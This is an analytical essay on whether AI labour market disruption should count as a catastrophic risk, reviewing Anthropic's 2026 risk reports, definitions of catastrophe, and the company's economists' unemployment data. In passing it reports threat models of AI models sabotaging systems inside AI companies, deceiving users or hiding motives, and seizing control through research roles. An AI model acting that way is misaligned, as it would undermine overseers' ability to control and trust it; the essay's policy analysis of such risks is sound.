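# Should AI Labour Market Disruption Count as a Catastrophic Risk, and How Do Developers' Risk Reports Treat It?

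## What a catastrophic risk is and what a developer's risk report does

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish documents on whether those models could contribute to a catastrophe. These documents cover chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that escape human control, and AI that carries out AI research at growing speed. They generally leave out labour market disruption, meaning large and fast changes that AI causes in employment, hiring or wages, whether or not total employment falls. Yet some of these companies expect such disruption and discuss it openly elsewhere.

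Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, assessed four categories of catastrophic risk in its February *Risk Report* (2026): two on chemical and biological weapons, one on sabotage by AI models, and one on automated research and development (R&D). An appendix mentions jobs as the subject of separate research. Four months later, Anthropic (2026) issued an *Economic Policy Framework* for the United States, with responses to three levels of disruption, the worst of which is unemployment above any historical peak. Anthropic presents these as scenarios and declines to predict which will occur. However, Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly forecast disruption on a scale and timetable that the company's economist, Peter McCrory, does not accept.

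This isn't necessarily a contradiction. A hospital that expects a budget crisis doesn't put it in its infection-control report. But "catastrophic" is a much looser term than "infection", so it's less clear what a report on catastrophic risk should cover.

### Frameworks, system cards and risk reports

A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on severe risks. In it, the developer names the risks it will assess and commits, more or less firmly, to certain steps when a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* are examples. One of Anthropic's thresholds is a model that could significantly help a person with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon. For each threshold, Anthropic lists the safeguards it plans for itself and a more ambitious set that it recommends to the whole industry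 but won't promise to adopt alone.

Anthropic publishes a system card with each model it releases, describing how that model performed and behaved in testing.

A risk report covers the company's activities as a whole. Anthropic introduced the requirement in February 2026, according to the version history of its scaling policy (Anthropic, 2026). It now promises a report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. Much of the test evidence comes from the system cards. In the risk report, Anthropic adds a judgement on its safeguards and a conclusion about how much danger remains despite them. According to The Decoder, OpenAI instead planned separate reports on capabilities and safeguards, both of which would inform its decisions on whether to approve a model.

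The order of steps in a risk report matters for the question of jobs. Anthropic's staff first choose their threat models, which describe how an AI capability could lead to a harm. They then test the AI models for the capabilities and behaviour that each harm would require. Finally, they assess the safeguards, state the remaining risk, and say whether the benefits justify it. In one threat model in the February report, for instance, individuals or small groups with few resources use AI to obtain chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, knew a great deal of biology and chemistry, so the case for safety had to rest on safeguards: automatic filters that screen conversations as they happen, payments to outsiders who find ways around the filters, vetting of users who get exemptions, and protection against theft of the model. Anthropic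 judged the remaining risk "very low but not negligible".

If the company put mass job loss through the same steps, the threat model would be easy to write, and testers could measure how much of a paralegal's work a model can do. Safeguards would be harder to design. A filter can separate a would-be poisoner from a chemistry student, but it would have no misuse to block in the case of displacement (the loss of a job, or of the chance to get one, because AI does the work), which comes from customers using the product as the seller intended.

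That can't be the whole explanation, because automated R&D has the same feature and Anthropic includes it. The company wants its models to do research well, but it also worries that very fast research could upset the balance of power within and between nations. The safeguards it listed against this in February were mostly continued monitoring. So a risk report can include a harm that spreads through society and grows out of ordinary use.

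Risks left out at the first step escape most of the later scrutiny. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, reviewed a section of Anthropic's February report on AI R&D. Its reviewers found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey response as a negative answer, and they objected that the company had overlooked how much AI might speed up research before fully automating it. They could make these corrections because Anthropic had presented a survey and an argument that they could check. Anthropic had offered no comparable assessment of job loss.

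### What counts as catastrophic

One way to define a catastrophe is by the number of deaths or the financial loss. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to assessing risks that include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. California's law, SB 53, also uses thresholds, and Anthropic (2026), in its *Advanced AI Framework*, recommends that law's definition for the obligations it would like governments to impose. In its own scaling policy, however, Anthropic uses "catastrophic" to mean the most severe harms, without giving a figure.

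Scholars of global risk use a much higher threshold. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković edited a 2008 book on the subject, and its website, Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks*, gives their two markers. A disaster that killed 10 million people or cost $10 trillion would count as a global catastrophe, while one that killed 10,000 people or cost $10 billion would not. They saw no need to set a cut-off in between, although Seth Baum (2009), in *Review of: Global Catastrophic Risks*, treats the upper marker as the definition. An accident with 60 deaths, which would pass OpenAI's threshold, is therefore far too small to count as a global catastrophe for Bostrom and Ćirković.

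*Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) covers more than sudden physical destruction. The Oxford Martin School's page for the book lists totalitarian regimes and social collapse among its topics, alongside nuclear war and terrorism. The book's editors thought that much of the damage from many disasters comes afterwards, through their effects on social order.

Job loss could reach $10 trillion in lost wages if ten million workers each lost $50,000 a year for twenty years. But lost wages are not the same as economic loss. If AI does the work more cheaply, total output may rise while the money goes to other people, and Anthropic's worst scenario combines unprecedented unemployment with record output. Anyone who applied a dollar threshold to the whole economy might therefore find no damage, even though the people out of work had lost a great deal.

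A third kind of definition depends on whether humanity can recover. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population over a wide area but leaves recovery possible. It calls a risk existential when humanity could never regain its full potential. Extinction is the obvious example, but the paper also includes outcomes that everyone could survive, such as a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove or the permanent disempowerment of humans by AI systems.

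Grey and Segerie list mass unemployment as a possible catastrophic risk because it could destabilise entire economies and cause unrest. Their historical examples, the Black Death and the 1918 influenza, are measured in deaths. But the word "affects" in their definition is a weak point, because it doesn't distinguish a tenth of humanity dying from a tenth losing some income.

### Four things that job loss can mean

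For years, most people who thought about AI catastrophe firmly assumed that employment was outside their subject, as an exchange in the US Senate shows. On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a subcommittee of the Judiciary Committee. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's view that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal then suggested that Altman may have had in mind the effect on jobs, which he called "my biggest nightmare in the long term".

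The sentence comes from Altman's 2015 blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1*, and it refers to human extinction. The post adds that an engineered virus is more certain to arrive but unlikely to destroy every human, as such a machine might. At the hearing, Altman did not correct the misreading and talked about employment. He said that GPT-4 would automate some jobs away entirely, that better ones would follow, and that government would have to do most of the work of easing the change. Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, then remarked that he did not think Altman's worst fear was employment and that Altman had never told the senators what it was. Altman replied that he feared the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", but he did not mention extinction.

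Twitter users mocked the senator. In *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, Jess Whittlestone, posting as jesswhittles, called the mockery quite reasonable but asked whether the two threats were as different as they sound. She argued that if AI replaced almost all human work, people might become so irrelevant to the economy that they had little control over the resources they need to survive. She acknowledged that this depends on debatable assumptions, including that AI will take over a large majority of valuable work and that humans won't keep some high-level control over the systems doing it.

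Her argument is about an extreme case, so it doesn't justify calling a recession existential. Much of the confusion over whether job loss could be a catastrophe comes from using one phrase for very different events.

If an insurance company hands its claims work to AI, one of its claims handlers might be temporarily unemployed, spending six months out of work before finding a similar job at similar pay.

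Or she might find work within weeks at two thirds of her old salary and never earn as much again. A graduate who would have had her job may start in a lower-paid one and stay at that level. These lasting losses of earnings can happen while unemployment is low. Anthropic notes in its economic framework that people may also keep their jobs while the pay, security and quality of the work decline.

If thousands of firms do the same within a year or two, the result is a society-wide slump that also harms people whose jobs AI did not directly affect. Families who have lost a salary stop eating out and put off buying a car, so restaurants and car dealers lay off staff, and tax receipts fall just as more people claim benefits. Slumps can be terrible, but economies have recovered from them before.

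The last possibility is that most human work permanently loses its economic value. The claims handler retrains, but AI does the new job more cheaply too, and then the one after that. No occupation is left that would pay most people enough to live on.

These four differ in speed, duration and remedy as well as severity. A slump can be deep but end within a few years. Work could also lose its value permanently but slowly, over decades of economic growth and without a crash. Anthropic distinguishes a temporary shock from an enduring restructuring of the labour market, and warns that some measures that help in a shock could do harm in a restructuring, because they tie people's incomes more closely to employment when incomes need to depend on it less. Temporary unemployment may therefore not be a catastrophic risk, while the end of work's value may be one, and the cases in between are harder to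 classify.

### Six tests

Six tests help to sort them: scope, remediability, attribution, size, likelihood and permanence. They overlap with criteria that developers already use. OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 to count a capability as relevant only if the danger was plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, The Decoder reported. Anthropic weighs similar considerations together.

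Scope is about whether a harm belongs in a particular document. A developer can take a harm seriously and deal with it elsewhere. In 2025, for example, OpenAI moved AI-driven persuasion out of its framework and into its rules for model behaviour and its limits on political campaigning. The case for a narrow scope is that a team will probably handle a few dangers better than thirty. But if a developer moves a harm somewhere that has no thresholds or outside reviewers, the harm gets less rigorous scrutiny.

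Remediability concerns what governments and employers can do once the harm has begun. A government can send money to people who have lost their jobs, but nobody can recall a released pathogen, and this is perhaps the best reason for treating most job loss differently from weapons. Still, the help has to arrive in time, and many US states run unemployment insurance on old computer systems that, as Anthropic notes, could not handle the volume of claims in the pandemic.

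Attribution is difficult because the harm has to be traced first to AI and then to a particular developer's AI. Statisticians can count the unemployed every month, but a firm that cuts staff may be responding to interest rates or to over-hiring three years earlier, and may blame AI because that sounds better. A wave of layoffs also has no "single incident" of the kind OpenAI specifies. Identifying the developer is less of an obstacle than it looks. Anthropic already undertakes in its risk reports to estimate both the risk that its own systems add and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices, and the second estimate doesn't require identifying the developer responsible.

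Size and likelihood are separate tests, but people often multiply them, so that a one-in-a-thousand chance of 10 million deaths counts as 10,000 expected deaths. Comparing job losses with deaths in this way requires a common unit, and the only one in the definitions above is dollars, which work badly for the reasons already given. Baum avoids the problem by describing global catastrophic risks as those of the highest magnitude, whatever their probability. On that view, a near-certain but moderate loss of earnings would never qualify, while a remote chance of the end of human work might. The disagreement inside Anthropic is partly about likelihood. Fortune reports that McCrory concedes standard economic models allow for something like the upheaval Amodei fears if AI begins to automate innovation, but he doesn't expect it soon or on the scale Amodei has forecast.

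A permanent loss can still be remediable. A claims handler of 58 may never earn her old salary again, but a pension or a wage subsidy could make up much of it. A society in which hardly anyone can sell their labour might likewise pay every citizen a comfortable income, which by the usual measures would remedy the harm. But those citizens might not be able to make the payments continue once neither employers nor the state needed their work. That possibility connects Whittlestone's worry about jobs to the older worry about human survival.

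## Anthropic's Risk Reports of February and August 2026

In a footnote to its February report, Anthropic gives "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples of the severe harms it calls catastrophic. The company uses the term in its plain meaning and addresses the thresholds in laws such as California's SB 53 in separate compliance documents. Anthropic kept the footnote in version 3.4 of its scaling policy, which took effect on 8 July, a month before the second risk report.

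The second example could include some job losses, since a global system can break down without anyone dying. Pension schemes, mortgages and income taxes depend on most adults earning wages. If work lost its value in most large economies within a few years, "fundamental destabilization" would be a fair description. A recession in one country wouldn't qualify, and neither would a lasting pay cut for a few million claims handlers. A transition that goes well is harder to classify. According to *Anthropic AI Disruptions*, a report by the US broadcaster WBOC, Anthropic proposed basic income and shared ownership for the worst of its three levels of unemployment. If the payments arrived on time, the economic system would have changed fundamentally without becoming unstable.

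So the definition leaves room for at least the most extreme labour market disruption, and Anthropic needs some other reason to leave it out.

### Four priorities and the work outside them

Anthropic's February report assesses four risks: sabotage, automated R&D, known chemical and biological weapons, and new chemical and biological weapons. Sabotage means that an AI model working inside an AI company or a government tampers with systems or decisions and so makes a later catastrophe more likely. The known-weapons risk concerns small groups, while the new-weapons risk concerns expert-backed teams making weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic rated the risk from automated R&D very low, the risks from sabotage and known weapons very low but not negligible, and the risk from new weapons low with substantial uncertainty.

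In an appendix, the company lists its work on other risks. Some of its researchers work on child safety, political bias and self-harm, and others track the use of AI in cyberattacks. The Economic Index, an ongoing study of how people use AI at work, gathers data on AI's possible effects on jobs.

The risk report can still cover a subject that is on that list. The list also includes alignment research, which examines (among other things) whether models deceive their users or hide their motives, and which supplies much of the evidence in the report's section on sabotage. Anthropic could therefore run the Economic Index and also assess job loss as a catastrophic risk.

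Anthropic uses four criteria to rule subjects out. It weighs the size of the potential damage together with its likelihood, and looks for a clear role for AI beyond what other technologies and background conditions would cause anyway. It also checks each scenario against history and considers additional factors, including how hard it would be to get early warning. The report explains why each of the four priorities deserves its place. The appendix contains no similar analysis for job loss, but one isn't difficult to attempt.

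### The criteria applied to jobs

Anthropic sometimes makes a rough estimate of expected damage by multiplying damage by likelihood, and sometimes reasons informally. On such an estimate, an almost certain moderate harm can rank above a very unlikely disaster, so labour market disruption can rank highly even if it doesn't threaten civilisation.

Whether AI labour disruption could count as a catastrophe depends largely on what counts as damage. To show how harmful a pathogen could be, Anthropic cites estimates of the cost of COVID-19, including trillions of dollars in lost output and $10–17 trillion in future productivity and earnings lost through disrupted schooling. Another estimate, from the Institute for Progress, puts the harm to the United States alone at about $16 trillion, part of it damage to mental health. Lost earnings and poor mental health are also among the main harms of losing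 a job. It's hard to see why they should count towards a catastrophe when a virus causes them but not when AI does.

A 1% annual chance of another pandemic as costly as COVID-19 has an expected cost to the United States of $160 billion a year. US unemployment was 4.3% when Anthropic published its economic framework, and the framework's middle level is 10%. In a labour force of about 170 million, a rise from 4.3% to 10% would mean nearly 10 million more unemployed people. If each lost $50,000 in pay, the total would be about $485 billion a year. A one-in-three chance of such a year would therefore have roughly the same expected cost as the pandemic risk.

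The required probability of one in three is high, and lost pay overstates the loss to the whole economy if AI is doing the work instead. But the calculation also leaves out mental illness, missed mortgage payments and the effects in every other country.

People at Anthropic disagree about how likely AI is to cause a labour market catastrophe. Fortune reports that Amodei and McCrory both consider early-career workers in entry-level jobs with high exposure to AI the most vulnerable at present. They disagree about whether this is evidence of a coming catastrophe or a normal adjustment in a healthy labour market. Such disagreement needn't keep a risk out of the report, since Anthropic includes catastrophe from automated R&D while saying it has no consensus on how likely that is.

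Job loss might also matter because it could make a catastrophe more likely. Anthropic prioritises sabotage for this reason. It says that if AI models made a global catastrophe 50% more likely, the expected harm would be about half that of the catastrophe itself. The same reasoning could apply to mass unemployment. If it made an authoritarian takeover 10% more likely, its expected harm would be a tenth that of a takeover. Even a small increase could matter, though a credible estimate would be very hard to produce.

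Judged by damage and likelihood, a permanent loss of the value of work counts as a catastrophic risk if it is at all likely. A deep slump is a borderline case, and a brief rise in unemployment does not qualify.

AI's role in displacement is clear in one sense, because displacement means that AI does the work. It is arguably clearer than in a biological attack, where the attacker also needs materials, a laboratory and the wish to kill. But it is hard to separate AI's effect on employment from that of interest rates and other causes. Anthropic has a similar problem in assessing weapons risks. It concedes that AI's share of the damage from an attack would depend on how much the model helped and what the attackers would have done without it, but it doesn't exclude the threat for that reason. By the same standard, AI's role in job loss is clear enough to meet this criterion.

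In its historical check, which is worded for attacks, Anthropic gives lower priority to those that have been rare or have done little damage, unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change the pattern. Mass job losses have been neither rare nor harmless, so ordinary mass job losses pass the check. The extreme version, in which human labour becomes worthless, doesn't pass, because earlier machines took over particular jobs without having that effect. Anyone who expects the extreme version has to rely on the exception and argue that AI, unlike earlier machines, could also do the new jobs that appear as old ones are automated.

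That argument may be wrong, but Anthropic relies on the exception too. It acknowledges that terrorists have rarely used chemical or biological weapons and have caused limited casualties when they did. Fully automated research has no precedent.

Lack of early warning is the criterion for catastrophic risk that job loss meets least well. Anthropic thinks prevention makes most sense for threats that are hard to see coming, and notes that a biological attack might come without any warning. Unemployment figures, by contrast, come out every month. If the rate rose from 4% to 6% over a year, a legislature could extend benefits before it reached 10%, and try something else if that failed. Anthropic reasons similarly when it ranks chemical weapons below biological ones. A catastrophe would probably take many smaller chemical attacks, which would give the authorities a chance to detect them early.

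Anthropic said in March that it was building an early-warning system for a collapse in white-collar employment, according to Axios' *Anthropic launches AI job destruction detector* (2026). The company's economists, Maxim Massenkoff and McCrory, had found limited evidence of any effect on joblessness so far. They hoped that laying the groundwork in advance would identify disruption more reliably than analysis after the fact. A new index is useful because official figures may not give adequate warning. Layoff counts, for example, omit graduates whom no firm hires.

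Early warning is a good reason to worry less about job loss than about a pathogen, but only as long as governments can respond faster than firms can change. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) makes the company's economic proposals depend on being able to see and interpret disruption as it develops, and on having the infrastructure to deliver a response. If an insurer could replace its claims department in three months but a state needed two years to rebuild its benefits system, the state could watch the harm happen and still be too late to prevent much of it.

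Another factor is whether work on one threat helps with others. The filters that Anthropic built against weapons and a wage subsidy for displaced workers would each help with only one of the two threats. However, Anthropic already has to test how much of a skilled job its models can do, because it needs to know how close they are to automating research.

### The case for a short list

Anthropic's general reason for assessing only a few risks is that it expects this to produce better safeguards and better analysis than "spreading ourselves thin". METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated R&D was very low. This somewhat supports Anthropic's reasoning, because if the company struggled to make a sound case about research like its own, which it can observe every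 day, it might do much worse with the world's labour markets.

Still, the February report covers some risks much more briefly than others, with 45 pages on sabotage and five on automated R&D. Five pages on jobs wouldn't have taken much work, especially as Anthropic already employs economists who study the subject. Writing them presumably wouldn't have taken time from the people who test filters for bioweapons.

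A more serious objection is that no developer could meet the scaling policy's standard for displacement in general, because its customers decide which jobs to hand over to its models. For each threshold in the policy, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that its models won't cause the harm in question, or won't make it significantly more likely. If displacement were included, a developer would have to stop selling its models or treat the requirement as a formality. If it chose the latter, it might be tempted to treat the other thresholds the same way.

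Yet Anthropic already reports on one risk with a similar difficulty. Blocking every use of its models that might help someone design a new biological weapon would obstruct valuable research in the life sciences. Anthropic isn't sure that any way of making this risk very low would benefit society on balance. It still assesses the risk and says that it will keep studying the trade-off. It could likewise describe the harm from job displacement and publish measurements without promising to keep displacement below a certain level. The policy would permit this, because it treats the listed threat models as a minimum.

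Besides job loss, readers might question the omission of cyberattacks. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary on the August report, the blogger thezvi finds it odd that they are not among the core threats. The blogger considers concrete threat models useful but thinks a company that singles out three may come to neglect the rest. Most of the commentary's examples concern AI systems that misbehave, but the worry also applies to employment.

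Anthropic clearly explains that it omitted nuclear and radiological weapons from the February analysis because difficulty getting materials holds attackers back more than lack of knowledge does. It also says it is working with the US Department of Energy on the nuclear risks. The appendix gives no comparable explanation for omitting effects on jobs.

### Automated research and the people who do it

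The threat model on automated R&D comes closest to the labour market, because it is about AI doing the work of skilled staff. Anthropic thinks that most or all of the work needed to advance fields such as robotics, energy and AI itself may become automatable in the next few years. It worries that an authoritarian regime with a growing lead in AI could use it to gain a lead in science and technology, and with that more power to wage war and monitor its citizens. It also worries that AI systems with dangerous goals could exploit their position in research, with consequences up to humanity's loss of control over civilisation. Automated AI research could also make AI progress much faster and bring on many other risks. The company guesses that this is the threat from AI most likely to transform the world, and that the stakes could be several times those of the other three threat models.

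In this account, Anthropic does not describe the researchers whose work AI takes over as people who might be harmed. It does mention changes of power within nations, and a workforce losing its bargaining power would be an example, but the example Anthropic gives is about a regime and its technology rather than employers and their staff.

Even so, some of the February tests resemble a study of displacement. Anthropic asked 16 of its technical staff whether Claude Opus 4.6, with better tools, could probably replace an entry-level researcher within three months. None of them thought so. They said it couldn't manage a loosely defined week-long task and lacked the organisational knowledge to set priorities. However, they estimated that it raised productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%. On a separate set of research tasks, the model scored 0.613. Anthropic would have ruled out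 that it matched an entry-level researcher if it had scored below 0.6.

Anthropic took all this as evidence that the model was still far from automating its research, and so that the catastrophic risk was very low. That inference is sensible if the danger is runaway progress, but workers can be displaced long before a model can replace everyone in their occupation. If a tool doubles what each person produces, a firm with a fixed amount of work needs half as many people, although a firm with more work than it can handle may keep them all or even hire more.

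The threshold in the July version of the policy is far beyond that point. A model crosses it if it could fully substitute for all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress reaches double its previous pace, plausibly because of automated research. A laboratory racing its rivals might well pay five times a researcher's salary to get results sooner, whereas an insurer wouldn't pay five times a claims handler's salary to replace her but might replace her as soon as AI did most of her work for less.

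Anthropic arguably covers the worst labour outcome indirectly. McCrory conceded to Amodei that standard models allow for an upheaval if AI begins to automate innovation, and the company is already watching for that. Its R&D tests may therefore be a better early warning of the end of human work than any unemployment figure.

Anthropic's planned responses wouldn't help anyone who lost a job. They are stronger security, comprehensive logs of the company's AI development, systematic checks on its models' behaviour, and better attempts to break its own safeguards. As thezvi points out, these also don't address the concentration of power, a danger Anthropic names explicitly.

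### Research on jobs as a benefit

The scaling policy also requires Anthropic to explain whether the benefits of its work justify the risks. In February the company concluded that its continued development and deployment of AI pass "a societal cost-benefit test". The benefits it counted include discounts for non-profits, help for scientists, safety methods that other developers can copy, and information for policymakers and the public, including data on how AI could affect the economy and the job market.

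The downsides in that part of the report are the four assessed risks and the possibility that Anthropic speeds up AI development at other companies. Job losses are not among them. The closest point is that faster development may reduce the world's opportunities to understand AI, adapt to it and regulate it. Adapting would presumably include efforts by workers and employers, but Anthropic doesn't mention them there.

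This looks lopsided. A factory that counted its air-quality monitors as a public service and left out the smoke would face obvious complaints.

Anthropic has two reasonable defences. First, it counts only the benefits it adds beyond those of the industry as a whole, and it could count harms the same way. If a rival would have sold the insurer much the same software, Anthropic has put few additional claims handlers out of work. Second, it also leaves out the ordinary gains from automation, such as cheaper insurance. Those gains may well exceed the losses, so adding only the lost wages would distort the comparison in the other direction.

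The first defence is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic also considers, for each of its four risks, what would happen if every developer had similar models and practices, and it could do the same for jobs. The second is stronger, but cheaper insurance mostly benefits people other than the claims handlers. Society as a whole can come out ahead while millions of people are worse off, so even a full accounting of gains and losses wouldn't show whether those people had suffered a catastrophe.

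There is also a procedural explanation. The policy requires Anthropic to say whether benefits justify the "identified risks". The company doesn't identify job loss as one of them, so it doesn't weigh job loss against the benefits. Its initial choice of threat models therefore affects the final verdict, even though the test is supposed to be about society in general.

### What changed in August

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company grouped the two kinds of weapons risk together, renamed sabotage "misalignment in high-stakes settings", and raised its rating of that risk from very low to low. It also rated the risk from automated R&D as low, with less confidence than before, thezvi reports.

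Confidence was lower partly because the models had become too capable for the company's most concrete evaluations, which no longer registered improvements, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Model 2 is a system that Anthropic uses internally and has no plans to release.

The company therefore tried a harder test, built from technical problems that its staff had already solved. Model 2 diagnosed the root cause of 62.8% of them, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, a slightly less capable model. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. According to thezvi, a substantial number of the company's engineers now said that AI could replace junior employees within several months. In the February survey, none of the 16 participants had expected anything like this within three months.

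Anthropic also looked for acceleration in other industries. One interviewee estimated that AI had sped up robotics research by 10%. In biotechnology, physical bottlenecks had kept the effect small. Anthropic wanted to know how fast technology was advancing, not how many researchers the interviewees' firms would need, though a labour economist might have asked similar questions.

These results probably matter more for jobs than anything in the February report. Junior research engineers hold the kind of job that Amodei and McCrory consider most vulnerable. But Anthropic's engineers work almost entirely on computers, know the models unusually well and have strong reasons to use them heavily, so their experience may be a poor guide to AI's effects in a hospital or a town hall.

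The August report mentions labour market disruption by name in section 5.3, which covers the benefits of having Anthropic at the frontier of AI. The passage cites the company's prominent public discussion of the subject, its economics research team, the usage data that team publishes, and the Economic Policy Framework. thezvi lists "engaging with risks of labor market disruption" among the benefits Anthropic claims in the section, along with its support for safety legislation and its work on model welfare.

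In its February report, Anthropic cited its research on jobs as one example of how it informs the world. In August, it called labour market disruption a risk and claimed credit for its response, but it gave the risk no threat model or rating and did not include it among the three threats it assessed. It again concluded that its continued development of AI passes a cost-benefit test. The blogger sees merit in several of the claimed benefits but says Anthropic can't be objective about that conclusion.

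Another part of the August report shows the practical value of a full assessment. Anthropic disclosed that its filters against bioweapons had not run on some traffic from outside contractors for almost a year, a gap that affected roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The scaling policy requires the company to report noteworthy departures from the safeguards it has described, including embarrassing ones, but sets no such requirement for its economic research.

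External reviewers could in principle challenge the choice of risks, but METR reviewed only the automated R&D section of the February report, and a reviewer of one section has little reason to ask why others are missing. Anthropic's instructions for reviewers don't encourage that question either, since they ask whether a report contains enough information to assess the risks that the company has identified.

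Anthropic must get a full external review only if a model crosses the automated R&D threshold and the company has made significant redactions to the public report. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can request one at other times but had not done so for the August report, according to thezvi.

Reviewers have some influence when they find a specific fault. After its work on the February report, METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version as the two had discussed. The scaling policy also requires the company to publish its criteria for choosing threat models, and reviewers may dispute any of its key claims. A reviewer could therefore apply the four criteria to job loss and ask Anthropic where it disagrees.

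## Anthropic's forecasts and policy proposals on jobs

In May 2025, Dario Amodei told Axios that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to 10–20%. He urged companies and policymakers to stop "sugarcoating" the danger (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*).

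### Economic disruption in Amodei's essay

Amodei returned to the subject in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He asks the reader to imagine that a new country appears around 2027 with 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and working ten times as fast as everyone else. He thinks a national security adviser should worry about five things. The country might have hostile goals. Terrorists might use its people to cause destruction. A dictator or a rogue company might use them to seize power. Even if the country only traded peacefully, it might cause mass unemployment or an extreme concentration of wealth. Finally, the speed of change might destabilise the world in other ways.

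Economic disruption is fourth on Amodei's list of five risks. He calls the first three security risks, and he begins his discussion of the economy by supposing that someone has solved them. But he describes all five together as a "serious civilizational challenge".

Most items on the list have a counterpart in Anthropic's risk reports, but unemployment does not. Hostile goals correspond to the sabotage assessments, terrorism corresponds to the weapons assessments, and the assessments of automated R&D cover part of the worry about seizing power. An essayist can raise a worry without having to test for it, but it seems unlikely that the company leaves jobs out because its leadership considers them minor.

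Amodei gives a conventional account of how employment normally survives new machines. Some 250 years ago, 90% of Americans lived on farms. Threshing machines did part of a farmer's work and made the rest more valuable. Even when machines do 90% of a job, people can do ten times as much of the other 10%. Eventually machines did nearly all the farm work and farm employment collapsed, but the workers moved to factories and later to offices.

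He would bet "pretty strongly" against a repeat, for four reasons. AI is improving faster than people can adapt. It also covers so much mental work that a junior analyst who loses a job in finance can't simply move to consulting or law, and it will probably be good at whatever new jobs appear. It has tended to overtake weaker performers before stronger ones, so it may displace people by general ability, which retraining can't easily change. Finally, older machines had gaps in their abilities that left people something to do, but AI developers look for such gaps in their models and fix them through training, often within months.

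Of these reasons, speed makes a painful slump more likely, but Amodei acknowledges that a labour market can recover from a fast shock. The case for a permanent loss depends on AI affecting many kinds of work and overcoming its remaining weaknesses. If AI took over most of today's office work but remained poor at new kinds of work, displaced workers could still move into those new jobs, as farm workers once did.

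Amodei also answers several objections. He thinks slow adoption by big companies would only delay the disruption, and that start-ups with few employees may replace the slow companies. Manual work may not be safe for long, in his view, because AI will speed up robotics. He is less sure about jobs that need a human touch, and his evidence there is thin. Part of it is that his sister found Claude's bedside manner better than her doctors' during a difficult pregnancy.

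The most technical objection rests on comparative advantage, the long-standing economic argument that someone who is worse at everything can still find work because the more capable party gains by concentrating on what it does best. Amodei replies that this doesn't guarantee a decent wage, or any work at all once there are small costs to hiring people. Suppose AI could do an hour of a claims handler's work for five cents. An insurer would have no reason to pay her more than that for the hour, and putting her on the payroll would cost more than she earned. Amodei's reply depends on AI labour being plentiful. If chips and electricity stayed scarce, the same work might cost five or fifty dollars.

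Amodei also worries about the concentration of wealth. John D. Rockefeller's fortune came to about 2% of US output, a share that would be $600 billion today, and Elon Musk already had about $700 billion when Amodei was writing. Amodei fears that ordinary citizens will lose their influence over government once the economy no longer depends on their work.

He proposes remedies ranging from better data to philanthropy, but he expects that a problem this large will ultimately need government intervention, especially progressive taxation. He sees all of these measures as ways to buy time.

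### Looking for the effects

In March, Anthropic economists Massenkoff and McCrory published a method for detecting whether the forecast disruption to jobs had begun. They started with a US government database that breaks about 800 occupations into tasks. They checked each task against an earlier rating of whether a language model could at least double the speed of the work, and then against records of what people use Claude for.

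A task adds to an occupation's "observed exposure" only if a model could plausibly do it and people use Claude for it at work often enough. The task counts in full if Claude does it outright and by half if Claude assists a person. Suppose claims handlers spend 40% of their time on letters that Claude writes alone, 20% on assessments with its help, and 40% on phone calls without it. Their exposure is 40% plus half of 20%, or 50%.

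Computer programmers had the highest exposure, at 75%. About 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, had no measurable exposure. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) later used the measure in a model of the economy, in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. They report an average of 14% across all US occupations and consider this figure conservative. It is based on the use of one company's product.

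Massenkoff and McCrory then used the government's monthly household survey to compare unemployment in the most exposed quarter of the workforce with unemployment among workers with no exposure. The gap between the two groups had barely changed since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. They estimated that they could have detected a change of about one percentage point. That is enough to rule out a white-collar version of the 2007–2009 recession, which would have doubled unemployment in the exposed group from 3% to 6%. But one percent of a quarter of the US labour force is more than 400,000 people, so they could have missed a smaller loss.

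The economists did find that workers aged 22 to 25 were about 14% less likely than in 2022 to start a job in a highly exposed occupation in any given month. The result was barely statistically significant, and they found no such fall among older workers. Some of the young people might have stayed in their existing jobs, taken different ones or gone back to school.

The hint is compatible with the null result because the survey assigns unemployed people to an occupation by their previous job, so a graduate who can't find a first job isn't counted under any occupation. If AI mainly stops firms from hiring beginners, comparing unemployment rates by occupation is a poor way to detect it.

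### McCrory against Amodei

In a July essay on X, McCrory used newer data and again found that unemployment had not worsened among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people automate with Claude, relative to other workers. The overall unemployment rate was 4.2% in June, with roughly one vacancy for each unemployed person. He didn't expect the rate to be noticeably higher a year later, at least not because of AI.

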